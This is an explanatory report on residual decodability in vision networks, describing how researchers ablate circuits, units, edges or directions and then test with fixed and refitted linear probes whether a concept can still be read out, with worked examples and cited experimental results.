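# Residual decodability of visual concepts after circuit ablation

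## Deleting a circuit and decoding what is left

Residual decodability is how well a simple classifier can still read a concept from a neural network's internal activity after researchers have deleted the part of the network that seemed to compute it. The measure belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks reach their answers. A basic method in this field is to delete a component and infer its job from what the network can no longer do. Decoding is another, and the two often give conflicting results. A network may stop recognising a class altogether while its remaining activity still separates that class from the rest.

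In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They forced selected units in one late layer to output zero. On the task of telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing scores 50%, the intact network scored 81.4%. Without the four units that mattered most, which respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, it scored 64.0%. Without the top twenty it scored 53.5%, although accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they instead kept those twenty and deleted the layer's other 492 units, the ski-resort score was still 77.7%. These results suggest but do not prove that the twenty units hold what the network has learned about ski resorts.

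Bau and colleagues did not train a new classifier on the 492 units that survived. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) ran that half of the test in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, on networks that had lost a class by other means. They studied machine unlearning, a family of methods that edit a trained network so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The method closest to deletion removes from the network's features the directions that the unwanted class occupies. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this method reduced accuracy on the forgotten class from 94% to zero, but a new linear classifier trained on the edited network's last-layer features recognised 61.8% of the same images. Another method, which retrains the network on random labels for the class, also reduced accuracy to zero, and the new classifier reached 92.5%.

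In the same experiment, Gao and colleagues also trained a network from scratch without any images of the class, and a new linear classifier on its features still scored 77.4%. Features learned for nine classes can be enough to identify a tenth, so a successful readout need not be a remnant of what the edit was meant to remove. However, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) ran a similar check on the same photographs and found that the class was no longer linearly separable in the network retrained without it.

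### The parts of a vision network

A neural network for images is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list and passes it on. A unit produces one of these numbers, called its activation, for a given image. In a convolutional network such as VGG-16, a layer slides a set of small filters across the image, and each filter produces a map of activations, called a channel, with one activation for every location. Bau and colleagues use "unit" to mean a filter, so silencing one of their 512 units blanks an entire map.

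A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. Many models add a CLS (short for "classification") token, which corresponds to no patch and collects information from the others for the final classifier. Other models average all the tokens. The tokens then pass through a series of blocks. Each block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information between tokens, and a small network that processes each token separately. AION-1, the astronomy model that Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, turns a galaxy image into 576 patch tokens and has twelve blocks with twelve heads each.

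Each component, such as an attention head, adds its output to a token's vector rather than overwriting it. This running total is called the residual stream. If x is the vector before a component f acts, the vector afterwards is x + f(x). Some convolutional networks do the same. An early block's output stays in the sum unless a later one cancels it, so deleting a component removes one term and leaves the others for later layers to use.

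A circuit is a small set of units, channels, heads or connections that researchers say computes a given class or concept. Researchers look for circuits in many ways. *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks* (Andrade and Konkle, 2025) scored every connection in AlexNet, an older convolutional network with 1,000 output categories, by its estimated contribution to one category's output. The researchers then removed connections, starting with the lowest scores, until accuracy fell below a threshold. The remaining circuits averaged 47.5% accuracy on new images, compared with 52.3% for the whole network. Some categories had nearly separate circuits, but most circuits overlapped heavily, so deleting one category's circuit will usually damage others as well.

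Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero, to its average over many images, or to its value on another image. Since almost any damage might slightly reduce a network's accuracy, a careful experimenter also ablates the same number of randomly chosen components for comparison. In vision transformers, *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports that ablating the circuits its method found lowered accuracy by 33.85 percentage points, while ablating as many random nodes lowered it by 0.81 points.

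The decoding half of the test uses a linear probe: a linear classifier that researchers train on the network's activations to predict a label, with the network itself left unchanged. For an activation vector h, the probe computes a score w·h + b for each class, where the weights w and the constant b are all it learns, and picks the class with the highest score. For a measured quantity such as size, the probe is a linear regression, and its usual score is R², the share of the quantity's variation that it predicts. The restriction to weighing and adding is deliberate. A more powerful classifier could work the concept out for itself from raw ingredients, while a linear one succeeds only if the activations already have the concept in a form that a single further layer could pick up. (After an ablation one can keep the old probe or fit a new one, and the results may differ sharply.)

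### Information present and information used

A probe tests whether the activations contain information about the concept, while an ablation tests whether the network uses a particular component to reach its answer. This report examines a test that combines the two, and most of the difficulty in interpreting it comes from confusing whether the information is present with whether the network uses the component.

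In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle distinguish two senses of the word. Lowercase "representation" is information that a system encodes in any format, so the pixels of a photograph qualify. "Representation" with a capital R is encoded information that the system reads out and that contributes to its behaviour. Measuring how well activity predicts or reveals something establishes only the lowercase kind. They argue that establishing the capital-R kind requires disturbing the system and seeing what changes.

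In a small demonstration of their own, the researchers fitted two linear models that predict, from a layer of AlexNet, how strongly a face-selective region of one person's brain responds to an image. The models used different constraints on their weights and predicted new responses about equally well. For each model, the researchers silenced the 1% of AlexNet units with the heaviest weights and measured which of the 1,000 categories the network then failed to recognise. The two patterns of failure correlated at only 0.149. Silencing one set of units impaired recognition of categories whose pictures often include faces, such as trombones, while silencing the other impaired recognition of container ships and poles.

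In the first block of AION-1, how well a probe can decode a concept from a head can be a poor guide to how much the model relies on that head to predict redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light that serves as a proxy for distance. The head that Zhang and colleagues label Head 1 gives the best probe for how spread out a galaxy looks, with an R² of 0.767 against 0.643 for the next head. Yet zeroing Head 1 changed the R² of the redshift predictions by less than 0.002, for both compact and extended galaxies. Spatial extent did matter to the task, because the R² for redshift fell from 0.931 to 0.556 when the researchers replaced every galaxy image with a compact blob of the same brightness. A linear probe on Head 3 recovers little about the dust that dims a galaxy (R² of 0.264), but zeroing that head lowered the R² for redshift by 0.052, while zeroing any other head in the block lowered it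 by no more than 0.003.

### Where the dispute began

The argument over what decoding proves predates these networks and goes back to a brain-imaging experiment that Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues published in 2001 as *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*. Earlier scans had found areas on the underside of the temporal lobe that respond most strongly to one kind of picture, such as the fusiform face area for faces and the parahippocampal place area for scenes. On the modular reading, each of these areas is specialised for its category. Haxby and colleagues proposed instead that each category evokes a pattern across a wide stretch of cortex, in which both weak and strong responses carry information.

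Six people viewed faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled nonsense images in a scanner. The researchers split each person's data into even-numbered and odd-numbered runs and compared the patterns of activity pair by pair. They counted an identification as correct if, for example, the chair pattern from the even runs correlated better with the chair pattern from the odd runs than with the shoe pattern. The method was right in 96% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance.

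The specialised areas could have supplied all the information behind that result, which would fit the modular reading. To test this, the researchers took each pair of categories and removed every voxel (the small block of tissue a scanner measures) that responded most strongly to either one. This left about 15 of the original 23 cubic centimetres, and accuracy was 94%. Because a scanner's signal blurs between neighbouring voxels, they repeated the analysis with the adjacent voxels removed too. This discarded an average of 58% of the data, and accuracy was still 92%. Used alone, the region that responded most to faces identified categories with 83% accuracy, although it was not reliably better than chance for shoes.

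Brightness or contrast is unlikely to explain the patterns. In an older data set, Haxby and colleagues matched the patterns for line drawings of faces, houses and chairs against those for photographs of the same categories. Identification was 96% correct even in cortex that responded most to neither category in the pair.

The more durable objection accepts all of this but denies that it bears on recognition. Researchers can tell houses from chairs by correlating scans of face-selective cortex, but the rest of the brain may never use those patterns to recognise houses. Prince and colleagues use this case to illustrate their distinction, in which a pattern that doesn't contribute to recognising houses represents them only in the lowercase sense. Advocates of modules can also point to patients with prosopagnosia, who lose the ability to recognise faces after brain damage. Haxby and colleagues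 acknowledged that their results didn't explain such selective losses. They added that the lesions tend to be large, and that nobody had shown that the critical damage was in the small region that responds most to faces.

Researchers can silence chosen units in an artificial network, which they cannot do in a scanner study. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained AlexNet on photographs without category labels and found that some units still became selective for faces, bodies, scenes or written words. They added a linear readout for 1,000 categories, then silenced the face-selective units. Accuracy on the ten most affected categories fell by 53.2 points (a label counted as correct if it was among the five best guesses). Silencing the scene-selective units instead raised accuracy on the same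 ten by 2.4 points. Silencing random sets of the same number of units produced no meaningful differences between categories. This is good evidence that selective units have distinct functions in that network. It does not refute the distributed interpretation, because the researchers did not retrain the readout after silencing the units. A readout that relied on face units would fail without them even if the remaining units still separated the categories.

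The specialised tuning now looks less mysterious than it did in 2001. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* (Janini and Cichy, 2026) found that face- and scene-selective units in networks trained without labels share most of the known preferences of the corresponding brain areas. But a unit's preferences only show what it encodes.

### What a surviving signal can mean

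The Haxby experiment differs from an ablation because the researchers only left voxels out of a calculation. The cortex in those voxels was still working normally and may have been sending information to the regions they kept. Ablated units send no information to the rest of the network, so if a newly trained probe can still decode the concept after the supposed circuit is ablated, the signal cannot be coming from the circuit's output on that image.

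The information that a probe still decodes after the circuit is deleted may come from units that already encoded the concept. In that case, the circuit held one part or one copy of a code spread over much of the layer, and a probe trained on the remaining units reads the other parts or copies. Layers after the damage may also derive the concept again from inputs that the ablation left intact, especially in a transformer, where the residual stream still carries what the other components have added. Or the information may have no function in the network and be an accidental by-product of features that serve other classes, much as a network can have features that distinguish a class it was never trained on.

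More than one of these explanations can be true at once. In AION-1, Zhang and colleagues trained a new probe on the eleven heads other than Head 1. It recovered spatial extent with an R² of 0.771, about as well as Head 1 does alone, so the information was spread across heads. They then applied concept erasure, which alters activations so that no linear probe can read the concept, to the whole output of the block. The R² for spatial extent fell from 0.903 to zero, but by the end of the next block's attention step it was back at 0.909, against 0.912 in the untouched network. Even so, the R² of a linear probe predicting redshift from the final encoding dropped from 0.918 to 0.865, several times the 0.011 drop from a control erasure. A probe could therefore read the recovered signal as well as the original, but the recovered signal served only part of the original's function.

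## What is removed when a circuit is deleted

Deleting a circuit removes only what researchers have marked as part of it, so any leftover signal depends first on how they drew its boundary. In most methods, researchers choose one output, such as the network's score for "zebra", and estimate how much each unit or connection contributes to it. They then look for the smallest set that produces nearly the same output when everything else is switched off. Some also run the opposite test, switching off the set and leaving the rest running.

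Deleting a circuit tests whether the network can produce the output without it, whereas keeping only the circuit tests whether it is enough on its own. A circuit can pass one test and fail the other, and many studies of vision networks report only the results of keeping the circuit.

### From scores to circuits

The simplest approach ranks units by how much accuracy falls when each is removed. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, silenced single units in a version of AlexNet that recognises 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. They then removed units from one layer one by one, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing ten units this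 way lowered accuracy on the class by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference. This method identifies important units in one layer, but not the connections in earlier layers that drive them.

To trace those connections, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, scored kernels. A kernel is the small grid of weights through which one channel feeds one channel of the next layer. For a target channel f, they wanted a set of kernels, no larger than a fixed budget, that minimises the total change in f over a set of images:

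Σᵢ |f(full network, xᵢ) − f(pruned network, xᵢ)|

Each kernel either keeps its trained weights or is set to zero. Retraining is not allowed, so the circuit must already exist in the network. There are far too many possible sets of kernels to try, so the researchers scored each kernel separately. For the score that did slightly better than the others, they multiplied each of the kernel's activations a by the rate at which f changes with a, then averaged the absolute values |a · ∂f/∂a|. This estimates how much f would change if the kernel's output went to zero. The highest-scoring kernels form the circuit.

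In one case, 13 of the 12,864 kernels that feed a channel in AlexNet's third layer were enough to produce activations that correlated highly with the original ones across 2,000 images. Other channels lost their original behaviour after far fewer kernels were removed. The circuit also depends on the images used to find it. One channel responded both to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders. When Hamblin and colleagues scored the kernels separately on each group of images, they got two circuits that shared their first layer and then diverged. Each circuit reproduced the channel's response to its own group of images much better than to the other. A circuit found on one set of photographs may therefore omit kernels that matter for other photographs of the same class.

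Andrade and Konkle extended the method from single channels to AlexNet's 1,000 output categories. They replaced the network's score for a category with the score from that category's pruned circuit and counted how often the network still answered correctly. They adjusted one constant per circuit to correct for a general shift in its output. The circuits kept most of the network's accuracy, but each still contained roughly half of the network's weights.

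A later version of the method reduced this to 6%. In *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026) pruned positive and negative connections separately and chose how much to prune from each layer. The resulting circuits were 2% more accurate than the whole network, so they do not simply reproduce what it does. The amount pruned varied widely between layers. On average, a circuit retained about 93% of the weights in the first layer but only 5.2% in the sixth, where the median connection belonged to just three of the 1,000 circuits.

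Both AlexNet studies are keep-only tests. The figures from Andrade and colleagues suggest that deleting one of these circuits in full would remove nearly all of the first layer and leave the network unable to recognise much. It would be more sensible to delete only the late connections that few categories share, but that would leave the earlier layers intact, along with any category information they hold.

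*Granular Concept Circuits* builds circuits forwards from an image instead of backwards from an output. The units in a circuit are channels in a convolutional network, or hidden units of the small per-token networks in a transformer. The method starts from units whose response to the image ranks in the top 1% across the data set. It zeroes a starting unit and measures how far the activation of each unit in the next layer falls. A unit whose activation falls sharply joins the circuit if the images that activate it most overlap enough with those that most activate the starting unit. Repeating this layer by layer gives several circuits for one photograph. A picture of a scoreboard produced 17, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock.

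In *Granular Concept Circuits*, zeroing all the circuits for an image lowered the average output score of ResNet-50, a convolutional network with a residual stream, from 17.17 to 6.41. Zeroing the same number of random units lowered it only to 15.66. The damage varied widely among transformers. Accuracy fell from 81.9% to 36.9% in Swin, but only from 76.6% to 58.5% in a standard vision transformer, which still classified most images correctly without the circuits. The paper acknowledges that one concept may run through several pathways, especially when the threshold for joining a circuit is strict. However, loosening the threshold in ResNet-50 added units to the circuits but increased the damage only slightly, so adding units this way may not be enough to capture what is left.

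In a transformer, a connection, or edge, is one component's contribution to the residual stream as a particular later component receives it. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, began with all the edges between attention heads and per-token networks and tried removing them in turn. To remove an edge, they replaced its value for a photograph with its value for a copy in which the object had been cut out and the gap filled with plausible background. If the class score barely changed, they left the edge out.

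In ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, fewer than 10% of the edges were enough for near-perfect accuracy on the target class. Since the test images all belonged to that class, a circuit that favoured the class regardless of the image could also score well. But the researchers found that a circuit made by merging those for two classes could tell the two apart without further training. They kept these class circuits in their tests and did not delete them.

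In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) used still finer parts to study how CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, recognises abstract ideas in icons, such as "angry" in a picture of a face and fire. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a transcoder for each layer. A transcoder is a much wider network that reproduces the output of the layer's per-token network with only a small share of its own units, called features, active at once. The twelve transcoders have 589,824 features. For each image, the researchers traced positive contributions back from the concept's score, which gave circuits averaging 162 features.

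Ding and colleagues added random noise to these features instead of zeroing them. Fairly strong noise in the features that carried half of the traced contribution made the correct label roughly seven times less probable. The same noise in the same number of randomly chosen features outside the circuit had almost no effect.

### Units, connections and directions

Researchers can delete units, connections or a direction, and which they delete affects what a probe can still find in a layer. Suppose a concept raises the activation of one unit by 3 and of a second unit in the same layer by 1. After the first unit is deleted, the second unit's activation is still 1 higher when the concept is present. A newly trained probe can use that difference to detect the concept, unless the second unit's activation varies too much for other reasons.

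Deleting the connection from the first unit to the next layer leaves both differences in place. The unit's response doesn't change, so a probe on its layer performs exactly as before, and only later layers can lose information. When researchers delete one edge in a transformer, the sender's output still reaches every other component that reads it, so different components now receive different versions of the residual stream. An experimenter who wants to probe the residual stream after deleting edges has to choose which component's input to use.

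Removing a direction changes many units slightly and silences none of them. If v is a vector of length one that points along (3, 1), the operation replaces the layer's activations h with

h − (h·v)v

This operation removes all activity along v, including the concept's whole contribution to both units, and leaves activity at right angles to v unchanged. It removes the whole concept only because the example puts the concept in a single known direction. If the concept also added activity at right angles to v, that activity would remain.

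Żukowska and colleagues used a version of this operation against typographic attacks, in which written words on an image make CLIP misclassify it. They first found the edges that carry the attack. At each component that sends information along those edges, they estimated a direction v from the average difference between images with and without the text. They then computed how strongly the component's activity pointed along v,

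c = (h·v) / |v|²

and subtracted α·c·v wherever c was positive, where α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 1, this reduces positive values of c to zero but leaves negative values alone, so a probe could still find some variation along the same direction.

For one large word written across the image, the correction reduced the attack's success rate from 39.1% to 2.8%. Accuracy on the attacked images rose from 34.7% to 50.0%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about one point. The correction was much less effective along random edges. These results are good evidence that the chosen components carry the attack. They show that the written word has largely stopped controlling the answer, but the word could still be readable elsewhere in the activations.

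### Choosing what to put in place of a component

When a component is deleted, its output is replaced with another value, usually zero, because later layers still need an input. Zero is often harmless in convolutional networks, where many units already output zero whenever their input is negative. In a transformer, setting a token to zero can give later blocks an input they never normally receive. The network may then fail because of the unusual input rather than because it lacks the information the component carried.

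In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) measured how much this matters. DINO models learn from images without labels. Some have register tokens, extra tokens that correspond to no patch and give the model somewhere to store information about the whole image. The researchers studied DINOv2 without registers, DINOv2 with four registers, and DINOv3, which also has four.

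They replaced the registers after every block and compared four replacements:

- a vector of zeros
- the registers' average value at that layer, over 5,000 images
- random noise with the same mean and variance as the real values
- the registers from another image, shuffled separately at each layer

They scored classification with a linear probe on the CLS token for 1,000 classes, using 40,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. For segmentation, another linear probe labelled each patch with one of 21 classes, and the score measures how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones. The matching task involved pairing patches that show the same spot in two altered versions of a photograph. The results for the small versions of the two models with registers, in per cent, were:

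| Replacement | Classification, DINOv2 | Classification, DINOv3 | Matching, DINOv2 | Matching, DINOv3 | Segmentation, DINOv2 | Segmentation, DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | 67.3 | 62.0 | 69.1 | 78.9 | 71.3 | 78.5 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 25.4 | 64.3 | 57.8 | 61.7 | 47.6 |
| Average | 67.0 | 62.1 | 68.8 | 78.8 | 71.6 | 78.6 |
| Noise | 67.0 | 62.0 | 68.7 | 78.7 | 71.5 | 78.6 |
| Another image's registers | 67.8 | 62.0 | 68.5 | 78.6 | 71.2 | 78.6 |

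Zeroing the registers makes them look indispensable, but the other replacements leave every score within about a point of the intact model's. The same happened in larger versions. DINOv3's classification accuracy fell from 73.3% to 36.8% when the registers were zeroed and was 73.4% with each of the alternatives. Parodi and colleagues also found that a probe can read class information from individual registers. Since the models did just as well with another image's registers, these tasks do not depend on that information.

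The zeros did their damage by disturbing the other tokens. The researchers compared each patch's final vector with its vector in the intact model, using cosine similarity, where 1 means two vectors point the same way. Zeros reduced the similarity to about 0.6. With the other replacements it stayed above 0.95, and in DINOv3 it was at least 0.998. The researchers take this as proof that the replacements altered the model's internal state, but in DINOv3 the change was tiny, possibly because its registers differ little between images. If so, swapping them is a weak test of whether their content matters.

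Parodi and colleagues describe how they trained their probes but do not say whether they trained new ones for each replacement. If they did, the drop from 62.0% to 25.4% in DINOv3 would mean that zeroing made class information harder for any linear classifier to read. If they reused the old probe, much of the information might still be there in a changed form.

Matching, which uses no trained probe, also got worse in DINOv3, so an outdated probe cannot be the whole explanation. In DINOv2 with registers, zeroing lowered classification by 18.9 points but lowered success on a retrieval task by only 0.6 points. That task, which also uses no trained probe, was to search 2,000 photographs for another altered copy of the same one. The image could evidently still be identified from the features, though finding a copy of a photograph is much easier than naming its class.

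When the researchers replaced the CLS token with zeros or its average, classification accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance. They conclude that the CLS token, unlike the registers, carries content specific to each image. But they also replaced the token after the last block, and the classification probe reads the CLS token. The probe therefore received the same input for every image, so no probe, old or new, could have done better than chance, whatever the network had computed. A test of residual decodability has to read something other than the component the experimenter has overwritten.

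All four replacements remove the component's information about the current image, but they differ in how badly they disturb everything else. If a concept becomes hard to decode after zeroing, the experimenter should check whether the same happens after substituting the average or another image's value. The filled-in photographs that Żukowska and colleagues used have a different drawback, because they remove the object but keep its background. A deleted edge would still carry any clue the background gives to the class, such as grassland behind a zebra.

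### Why an incomplete circuit leaves something behind

Even with a well-chosen replacement, deleting a circuit cannot remove what researchers left outside it. Ding and colleagues measured how much a circuit can leave out. They kept the features in each circuit, ablated all the others, and then restored the others in order of how active they were. With only the circuit kept, the model scored close to a fully ablated model and about the same as with a random set of features of equal size.

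Restoring the most active 3% of the outside features brought the concept's score to 50% of its original value, and restoring 4% brought it to 98%. When the researchers instead kept a random set and left the real circuit ablated, the score stayed near the bottom even after they restored every outside feature. They conclude that the circuit is a necessary core that needs only a small share of the outside features to support it.

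If the percentages refer to all the features outside the circuit, a 4% complement contains about 23,600 features, well over a hundred times as many as the circuit. Around 95% of features are inactive on any given image, so these would be most of the active ones. The circuit is better described as an essential part of a broad pattern of activity than as the place where CLIP computes "angry".

If a circuit cannot produce the output by itself, something outside it must supply the rest, and that remains when the circuit is deleted. What remains need not represent the concept, however. The restored features may describe the fire and the face, from which a probe could decode "angry", or they may be general activity that later layers need to function normally. The recovery test cannot distinguish these possibilities well, because Ding and colleagues ablated features with strong noise, so restoring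 a feature both returned information and removed that feature's noise.

Passing the keep-only test does not rule out leftovers either. Suppose that two sets of connections, A and B, can each recognise zebras. A passes the test, but B still recognises zebras after A is deleted. Żukowska and colleagues found signs of this redundancy when they searched for each class's circuit 20 times, using a different sample of 128 images each time. Two circuits for the same class typically shared 60% to 80% of the edges that appeared in either one. The researchers interpret the differences as real alternatives within the model.

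Some of the variation probably comes from the search itself, since the overlap grew steadily with the number of images used. About a third of the edges appeared in at least nine runs out of ten, making them the strongest candidates for a core that every route shares. Deleting only the circuit from a single run could leave much of an alternative route intact. A stricter test would delete every edge that appeared in any of the 20 runs, but it would remove more connections that other classes also use.

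## Fixed and refitted probes on the ablated network

After an incomplete ablation, the remaining components may still carry the concept. Researchers can test this with two linear probes. A fixed probe is trained on the original network's activations and applied unchanged to the ablated network, while a refitted probe is trained on the ablated network's activations. Researchers who use only a fixed probe can mistake a rearranged signal for a lost one. A refitted probe can detect a rearranged signal, but on its own it may not reveal that the signal has changed in a way the network's later layers can't use.

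### Running the test

The experimenter first chooses which layer to probe and, in a transformer, which token. Ablation doesn't change the activations of earlier layers, so a probe there will score exactly as before. The ablated units carry no information either, so the probe should read the surviving units of the ablated layer, or a later layer. In a transformer, the concept may disappear from the CLS token but remain in the patch tokens, so a result for one token may not hold for the others.

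The images then need to be split into three groups: one for finding the circuit, one for training the probes and one for testing them. If the test images also helped to pick the circuit, its deletion will look more damaging than it would on new photographs. The test itself has five steps:

1. Run the intact network on the training images and train a probe to predict the concept.
2. Score this probe on the test images, which gives the intact accuracy.
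3. Ablate the circuit and run the network again on both groups of images.
4. Score the old probe on the ablated test activations without changing it.
5. Train a new probe on the ablated training activations, with the same number of images and the same settings, and score it on the ablated test activations.

The network's weights stay the same, except for any that the ablation sets to zero. The network's final layer is in effect another fixed probe, because it learned its weights from intact activations. An ablation study that reports only the drop in the network's accuracy has therefore done a version of step 4 but not step 5.

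Refitting a probe is also different from retraining the damaged network. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), researchers deleted filters from one layer of VGG-19, a convolutional network, then froze the earlier layers and retrained the deeper ones for at least five passes through the training images. The deeper layers could learn new nonlinear ways to compute the class from their inputs. Recovery after this retraining would not show that the class was linearly readable just after the damage, which is what a refitted probe tests.

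### When the two probes disagree

Suppose that a layer has two units and that both store the same label y, which is +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent:

h = (y, y)

A probe with weights (1, 0) reads only the first unit's copy of the label y, so it computes 1·y + 0·y = y and is always right. If the experimenter deletes the first unit, the activations become (0, y). The fixed probe then computes zero for every image, so its output no longer depends on the label, while a refitted probe learns the weights (0, 1) and is always right again. The layer still contains all the information about the label, but the fixed probe gives zero weight to the unit that holds it.

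The original probe could also have had the weights (½, ½) and been perfect on the intact layer. After the deletion it would compute y/2, which still has the correct sign. Two probes that were indistinguishable before the ablation can therefore give opposite results after it. Which one training produces depends on how it penalizes large weights. A penalty on squared weights is smaller for (½, ½), because ¼ + ¼ is less than 1, whereas a penalty on absolute weights is the same for both. Part of a fixed probe's score may therefore come from the choice of penalty, which the experimenter may have given little thought.

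A simpler change of format is a shift. If a unit's activation was y before the ablation and is y + 2 afterwards, the rule "positive means present" labels every image as present, although the distance between the two groups hasn't changed. Refitting only the probe's constant b would fix this. Andrade and Konkle similarly adjusted one constant for each of their pruned circuits. An experimenter can distinguish a shift from a rearrangement by refitting the constant first and the weights only afterwards.

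If both probes still score well, the concept has survived in much the same form. If both fail, the experimenter could not train a linear probe to detect the concept at that layer and token, though it may survive elsewhere or in a form that only a nonlinear classifier can read. A fixed probe should not clearly outperform a refitted one, because refitting could have recovered the old weights. If it does, the refitted probe probably had too few training images.

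Refitting failed in an experiment on a sequence network. In *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning*, Voce, Giannakakis and Clopath (2026) trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time and carries its activity forward. They added a module, loosely modelled on the cerebellum, that feeds a correction into the recurrent units at each step. The network had to report whether the latest bit in a string matched an earlier one in one task, and whether the last N bits contained an odd or even number of ones in the other.

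Silencing the module reduced accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points on the matching task and 45 on the odd-or-even task, where the network did little better than guessing. Accuracy did not recover when the researchers retrained the readouts, which is good evidence that the damage was more than a mismatch between the old readout weights and the new activity. But the module acted at every step, so each error could feed into the next. Deleting a circuit may do less harm in an image network that processes each photograph in a single pass.

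### A score for what remains

Raw accuracies are awkward to compare, because some concepts are easier to decode than others and have different levels of chance. A normalised score for residual decodability takes this into account:

S = (ablated accuracy − chance) / (intact accuracy − chance)

A score of 1 means that the probe does as well as it did on the intact network, and 0 means that it is guessing. If a refitted probe scores 0.86 after the ablation, the original scored 0.95 and chance is 0.50, then

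S = (0.86 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.36 / 0.45 = 0.80

So 80% of the above-chance accuracy survives. The share of the information that survives may be different, because accuracy is not proportional to information.

Chance may also be too generous a baseline. A network with random weights already separates many kinds of image, simply because the images differ. If a probe on an untrained network scores 0.70, this can take the place of chance in both parts of the formula:

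S = (0.86 − 0.70) / (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64

The ablation results are unchanged, but the score now measures how much of the improvement from training survives. The score becomes erratic as the untrained baseline approaches the intact accuracy. With an untrained baseline accuracy of 0.90, the same ablation gives −0.04 / 0.05, or −0.80. Publishing the raw accuracies alongside any ratio is safest.

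In *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026) use the same formula to measure how robust networks are to image corruption. In one experiment, they replaced two late layers of AlexNet with model neurons that combine their inputs on branching dendrites. They trained linear probes to identify 1,000 classes from the replacement's outputs, then added noise to the image pixels.

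For one type of model neuron, the probe scored 34.9% on clean images. On noisy images, the fixed probe scored 17.0% and a refitted one 24.7%. With chance at 0.1%, the normalised scores are 0.49 and 0.71. Refitting recovered about 43% of the accuracy the fixed probe lost, so a large part of the apparent loss was a change of format. The researchers corrupted the images and did not delete a circuit, so these results show only how much the two probes can differ in accuracy in a vision network.

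The experiment also shows that a probe's score depends heavily on its training. The network's final layer, itself a linear classifier, takes the same 4,096 outputs as input and reached 53.4% on clean images, compared with 34.9% for the probe. The probes had only 50 training images per class, which probably explains much of the difference. A low probe score can therefore mean that the probe had too few examples to detect a signal that was there. Using equal amounts of data before and after the ablation helps, but it may not remove the problem if the ablation leaves a weaker signal that takes more examples to learn.

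### Silencing the face units in AlexNet

The lesion experiment by Prince and colleagues is a detailed example of a fixed readout. Silencing face-selective units lowered AlexNet's score by 53.2 points on the ten worst-affected categories. They had trained the network without labels to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture and to make its output units as independent of one another as possible. To find face-selective units, they borrowed a procedure from brain imaging. They showed the network faces, bodies, scenes, objects, written characters and scrambled images, and selected the units that responded reliably more to faces than to every other kind of image. They found units for bodies, scenes and words in the same way.

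The researchers added a readout that took its input from the network's seventh layer. Before the lesion, its top five guesses included the correct category for 61.5% of images, averaged over the categories. They then lesioned the network by setting the face-selective units in all seven layers to zero, and ran the same readout again.

The worst-affected categories included several dog breeds and objects that often appear with people, such as seat belts and cradles. To avoid exaggerating the damage, the researchers used half of the test images to pick the ten most affected categories and the other half to measure the loss. Silencing the scene-selective units slightly improved accuracy on the same ten categories. Across all 1,000 categories, the losses from the two lesions correlated at −0.21, so the lesions did not simply harm whatever was hardest to recognise.

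Categories that strongly activated a group of units also tended to lose the most when the researchers silenced that group. This relationship almost vanished when they silenced the same number of randomly chosen units in each layer, so the number of units removed cannot alone explain it. The selective units matter to particular categories because of what they respond to.

Prince and colleagues tested the damaged network "without any further training", so the loss of 53.2 points was measured with a fixed readout. We cannot tell from this figure how much of the loss a refitted readout would recover.

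There are two reasons to expect at least some recovery. The researchers silenced units in the seventh layer as well, so some of the readout's weights were multiplied by zero. They had also trained the readout with a penalty on absolute weights, which left 85.4% of the weights close to zero. Each category therefore depended on relatively few units, much like the probe with weights (1, 0) that ignores a second copy of the label. However, they report that the results also hold for a readout trained without the penalty.

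There is also reason to expect incomplete recovery. When the researchers silenced face units only in the first five layers, the sixth layer's response to faces dropped sharply relative to its response to other images. The lesion therefore changed what later layers computed, as well as removing some of the readout's inputs. But a new probe can still detect faces from a weaker response if it differs consistently from the response to other categories.

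Prince and colleagues conclude that "distributed representation does not entail distributed functional readout". Even complete recovery after refitting would be compatible with that conclusion. But they added the readout themselves, so the lesion shows which units that readout needed. A network trained with labels from the start might have come to rely on different units.

### Controls for the deletion

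The experimenter should also run both probes on networks with random deletions of the same size, to measure how much decodability falls when the network loses that many components. If a refitted probe scores 0.86 without the circuit and about 0.87 after most random deletions, the circuit contributed little more to decodability than a random set of components would.

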